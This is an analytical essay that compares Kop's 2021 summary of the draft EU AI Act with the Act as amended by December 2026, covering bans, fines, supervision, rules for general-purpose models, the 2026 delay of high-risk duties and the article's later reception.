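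Governments have taken different approaches to AI. South Korea's law, which has applied since January 2026, is fairly close to the European model. It imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare, but it has no list of prohibited practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars). Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and sets no penalties for companies. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025. China has regulated particular technologies separately, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. In the US, Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

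An AI treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has attracted wider support. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU and 18 countries, including Canada and Japan, have signed it. Golpayegani and colleagues report that none of them had ratified it by March 2026.

This record shows that Europe has had some influence, but not that the world is following its lead. Even the resemblance between the Korean and European laws does not prove copying, since Korea and the EU had both endorsed the OECD's principles. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the expectation of a Brussels effect with the view that the AI Act is one approach among several and that governments learn from one another. The second view fits the evidence better so far. The EU has borrowed too, basing the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the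 OECD's.

### The comparison with the GDPR

Kop's third claim rests on a real precedent, the GDPR, which changed business practices and legislation well beyond Europe. Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen were already calling for a GDPR for AI in 2019, two years before his article.

But Kaminski and Selbst identify differences that make a repeat less likely. Some European countries had data-protection laws in the 1970s, and an EU directive followed in the 1990s, so by the time of the GDPR the authorities had experience and companies knew what to expect. The EU wrote the AI Act in about three years without a comparable earlier law. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also gives other governments a direct incentive to imitate it. If the Commission finds a country's data protection "adequate", companies can send personal data there from the EU without further safeguards.

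The Act relies on technical standards, and foreign values may enter European law through them. World trade rules generally require the EU to build on relevant existing international standards. The US published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and works to influence international standards, and China has become more active in the bodies that write them. The "values-based EU standards" that Kop expected foreign companies to adopt could therefore be partly American or Chinese in origin.

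### Where the article describes and where it advocates

Kop does not mark the change from description to advocacy. Readers can check his account of the risk levels and the CE marking against the draft, but his praise for the EU's leadership is an opinion about a proposal that neither the European Parliament nor the member states had yet adopted. He also states as fact his prediction that the rules will "forever change the way AI is formed."

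Kop also adjusted his advocacy to suit where he published it. The version of the article for the Commission's AI Alliance and the abstract on SSRN both omit the mention of 450 million consumers and the comparison with the GDPR, but keep the prediction and the closing advice that trustworthy AI by design "seems like a sensible strategy, wherever you are in the world".

Kop's enthusiasm did not distort the main structure or the figures, but his mistakes tend to favour the draft. He described self-assessment as external auditing for high-risk systems in general, and an advisory board as an enforcement body. His omission of the disclosure duties is an exception, because it makes the draft look weaker than it was. Brevity explains that omission, but not the words "externally" and "enforcement", which he could have left out. In their 2021 analysis of the same draft, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius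 warned that some provisions might be "largely ineffective".

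## From the draft to the law in force: what still holds in the article, and how later writers use it

Kop's outline of the AI Act has held up better than his details. The Commission's proposal took three years to become law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rewrote much of it in that time. They changed the law again with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The Act now runs to 113 numbered articles, up from 85 in the draft, so even provisions that survived unchanged often have new numbers.

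| Point | Kop's summary (2021) | 2021 proposal | AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four | Four groups of duties | Four, plus separate rules for general-purpose AI models |
| Bans | "Unacceptable risk", no list | Four practices | Nine practices, by the Commission's count |
| Top fine | 6% of turnover or €30 million | The same, for prohibited practices and poor data | 7% or €35 million, for prohibited practices only |
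| EU-level body | Board as "enforcement body" | Board that advises | Board that advises, AI Office that enforces |
| CE marking | Article 49 | Article 49 | Article 48 (Article 49 covers registration) |
| Disclosure duties | Omitted | Article 52 | Article 50, since 2 August 2026 |
| Start of high-risk duties | No date | Two years after entry into force | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### What remains of the pyramid

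The European Commission's *AI Act* page still shows a pyramid with four levels and gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. But under Article 6(3), which legislators added to the draft, a system with a listed purpose does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Its provider must document this judgement and enter the system in the EU database. The CV-sorting software could not qualify for this exception, because it profiles people and systems that do so always count as high-risk.

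The requirements for the tool are mostly those of the draft, with some corrections. Training data must now be free of errors "to the best extent possible", a standard that a real collection of CVs can meet. The employer, whom the law now calls the deployer, must assign competent people to oversee the tool and must tell applicants that it is being used. Since the 2026 amendment, the employer may also process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect bias. The draft gave this permission only to the provider.

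Kop's phrase "externally audited" is as misleading now as it was in 2021. Providers still assess most listed systems themselves, and the European Union notes in the 2026 regulation that notified bodies currently work only on the biometric systems among them. It also clarifies there that a product does not need an outside assessment merely because it contains high-risk AI.

The list of bans has changed much more. The 2024 law prohibited eight practices, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Several address criticism of the draft. The ban on social scoring now covers private companies as well as public authorities. The ban on manipulation now also covers systems that distort behaviour without being intended to, although the harm must be significant. The draft mostly required only disclosure of emotion recognition, whereas the AI Act forbids it in workplaces and schools except for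 medical or safety reasons. Legislators also banned predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions. The police kept their exceptions for live facial recognition.

Kop's point that AI products must also comply with sectoral laws still holds for medical devices. But the 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This is "a sectoral approach" in the amendment's words, and it is closer to the sector-specific regimes Kop recommended in 2020 than anything in the draft he praised in 2021.

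### Fines and supervision

Kop's figure of 6% is now wrong for every kind of breach. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, sets out the current maximum fines in Article 99: 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, 15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and 7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. As in the draft, the higher of the two figures applies to large companies.

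The CV-ranking company with a turnover of 2 billion euros would have risked a fine of up to 120 million euros under the draft for neglecting its training data. Legislators moved this breach to the middle level of fines, so the maximum is now 3% of turnover, or 60 million. The maximum for poor human oversight has fallen from 80 million to 60 million. Only a prohibited practice now carries a higher maximum than in the draft, at 140 million. The authorities cannot fine the company over its data or oversight until those duties start to apply in December 2027.

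Small companies gained much more, because the lower of the two figures now applies to them. Under the draft, a start-up with a turnover of 5 million euros could be fined up to 30 million for poor training data. The maximum is now 150,000. In 2026 legislators extended a similar rule to "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses. For a firm with 500 employees and a turnover of 100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules fell from 15 million to 3 million. The concession does not cover prohibited practices.

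Kop's mistaken account of supervision has become partly true. The European Artificial Intelligence Board still only advises, though a member state's representative now chairs it instead of the Commission. But the EU now has an enforcement body, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment widened the AI Office's responsibility for AI systems built on such a model by the same company or corporate group, and put the Commission in charge of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises, seal records, demand explanations from staff and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other companies. They would be responsible for the CV-ranking firm unless its own group had also developed the language model behind the tool, in which case the AI Office would generally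 be responsible.

### General-purpose models

The largest gap between Kop's article and the present law concerns general-purpose AI models, which he could hardly have covered. The 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended purpose, but a language model that can rank CVs, write poems and summarise court rulings has no single purpose. Under the draft, a company that turned such a model into a CV-ranking tool would have carried all the duties of a high-risk provider, while the company that trained the model would have had none, although it alone knew what was in the training data. Few people outside the field worried about this in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

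When Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the law on 9 December 2023, it included separate rules for general-purpose AI models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes these rules as a "parallel governance track" beside the risk classes. They have applied since 2 August 2025 and have two levels.

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks identified, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

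The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. Engineers commonly estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10^25 and is subject to the stricter duties. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

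This calculation leaves out how people use the model, which is the root of the objection in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers 2024), a working paper from the same Stanford-Vienna forum that published Kop's article. Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act do not follow it, including the rules for general-purpose models. Risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm is, and both vary with the setting. The basic duties apply to a general-purpose model whether people use it to write birthday cards or to assess asylum claims, and the threshold for the stricter duties measures the computation used in training, which is at best an indirect sign of danger. As training methods improve, a later model may be more capable but need less computation, and so stay below the threshold.

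The objection is accurate as a description, but there is a practical case for the threshold. A defect in a widely used model can reach thousands of products at once, most of them made by companies that cannot correct it. A developer can also estimate computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A crude number may be good enough to trigger closer examination if the Commission keeps it up to date. Ebers himself thinks the Act contains the tools to realign its application with risk.

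The pyramid Kop describes covers only the CV-ranking tool, but the tool's provider now depends on both sets of rules. The provider remains responsible for the tool, and the company that supplies the language model must give the provider documentation. Under the amended Article 25, the two companies must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

### The amendment of July 2026

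The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The CE marking procedure, which Kop's article treats as central to the law, does not yet bind any provider of high-risk AI. The disclosure duties his summary leaves out have applied since August 2026, although providers of generative AI already on the market had until 2 December to start marking its output as artificial.

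The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) named CV analysis among the uses affected, and reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the delay. According to the CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission said it wanted to streamline the law, cut compliance costs and make the EU friendlier to innovation. The legislators gave a more specific reason in the final regulation. The harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. In the legislators' view, keeping the original date did not justify the resulting increase in costs.

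Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the member states' delays more important than the standards, which public debate mostly blamed. She argues that the law can apply without standards, which are voluntary, but cannot work without authorities to enforce it. This is legally correct, but in practice a small company without a standard would have to work out for itself what counts as representative data, without knowing whether an authority would agree.

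The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the EU has only given itself more time. In her view, the main problems lie in the law's design. Standards bodies are trying to write standards for fields as different as healthcare and policing, and a standard that works in one may mean little in another. Notified bodies that can assess a product under several laws at once are scarce. Few companies apart from the largest developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027.

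Raposo also doubts that many companies will join the regulatory sandboxes, in which Kop saw "breathing room". The AI Act made them more attractive than the draft did, because participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith face no administrative fines. But participants are still liable for any harm they cause, and they get little else in return for close supervision. Sandboxes were optional under the draft. Each member state must now have one, though the amendment extended the deadline by a year, to August 2027. The amendment also allows the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level, with priority for smaller firms.

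Her criticism is strongest on the standards, since a new date does not make them easier to write. She goes too far in calling the changes more cosmetic than real, because the new regime for machinery, the lower fines for mid-sized firms and the AI Office's wider powers all change what companies must do or what they risk. Her objection about the threshold is also weaker than it looks, because the few developers who train models on that scale are the ones best placed to count.

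Raposo wants rules that companies can follow more easily. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, criticised the plan to delay the high-risk rules from the opposite side, before it was adopted. These rules do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly, so a delay lets more systems escape them, possibly for good. Under the adopted text, if the CV-ranking company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same version to private employers indefinitely without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The effect of the delay depends on what counts as a significant change. Most software companies revise their products often, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules would now have a reason to leave its design unchanged.

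The amendment also tightened the law in one place. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban most obviously targets "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. But the provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks the law if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. A user breaks it only by making the material on purpose. For image generators, the main requirement under the 2021 proposal would have been that users label their deepfakes. Raposo, otherwise very critical, calls the new ban a good rule that closes a real gap.

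### Who reads the article, and what they take from it

By 19 June 2026, SSRN had recorded 3,425 downloads of *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and 4,161 views of its abstract. The article ranked 8,616th on an archive with more than a million papers, which is high for an 11-page newsletter article, and the count excludes people who read it on Stanford's site. It has plainly found readers, but these figures do not justify calling it "widely cited". Someone who downloads a paper may never use it, and SSRN's statistics for the article do not include a citation count.

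Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence. A writer who describes the AI Act as a pyramid of criticality may not have read Kop, because the Commission drew its own pyramid for the 2021 proposal. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* explains the colours of the Commission's pyramid, from red for unacceptable risk to green at the bottom, and links the pyramid's idea of criticality to the German Data Ethics Commission.

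The same caution applies to outdated details in recent work. *Simplifying software compliance*, a 2025 paper on using AI to draft the technical documentation the law requires, cites Articles 28b and 52 for the transparency duties. Article 52 was the right number in the 2021 proposal, but those duties are now in Article 50. Article 28b was never in the Commission's draft. Parliament proposed it in 2023 for what it called foundation models, and the final law has no such article. The Article 28b citation cannot come from Kop, who wrote two years earlier. Kop's own reference to Article 49 could also mislead readers, because anyone who looks it up today will find rules on registering systems in a database.

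The SSRN entry, revised in February 2025, does little to prevent such mistakes. It does not record what changed, and its abstract still gives the maximum fine as 6%, although the adopted law had set it at 7% since the previous summer.

Kop has also written about regulating quantum technology, for which a product-safety law with graded duties would be an obvious model. A resemblance between his quantum proposals and the AI Act would not be enough to show that he took the idea from the Act. His long newsletter article on quantum law appeared in November 2020, and he had endorsed rules graded by risk two months earlier, both before the Commission published its draft.
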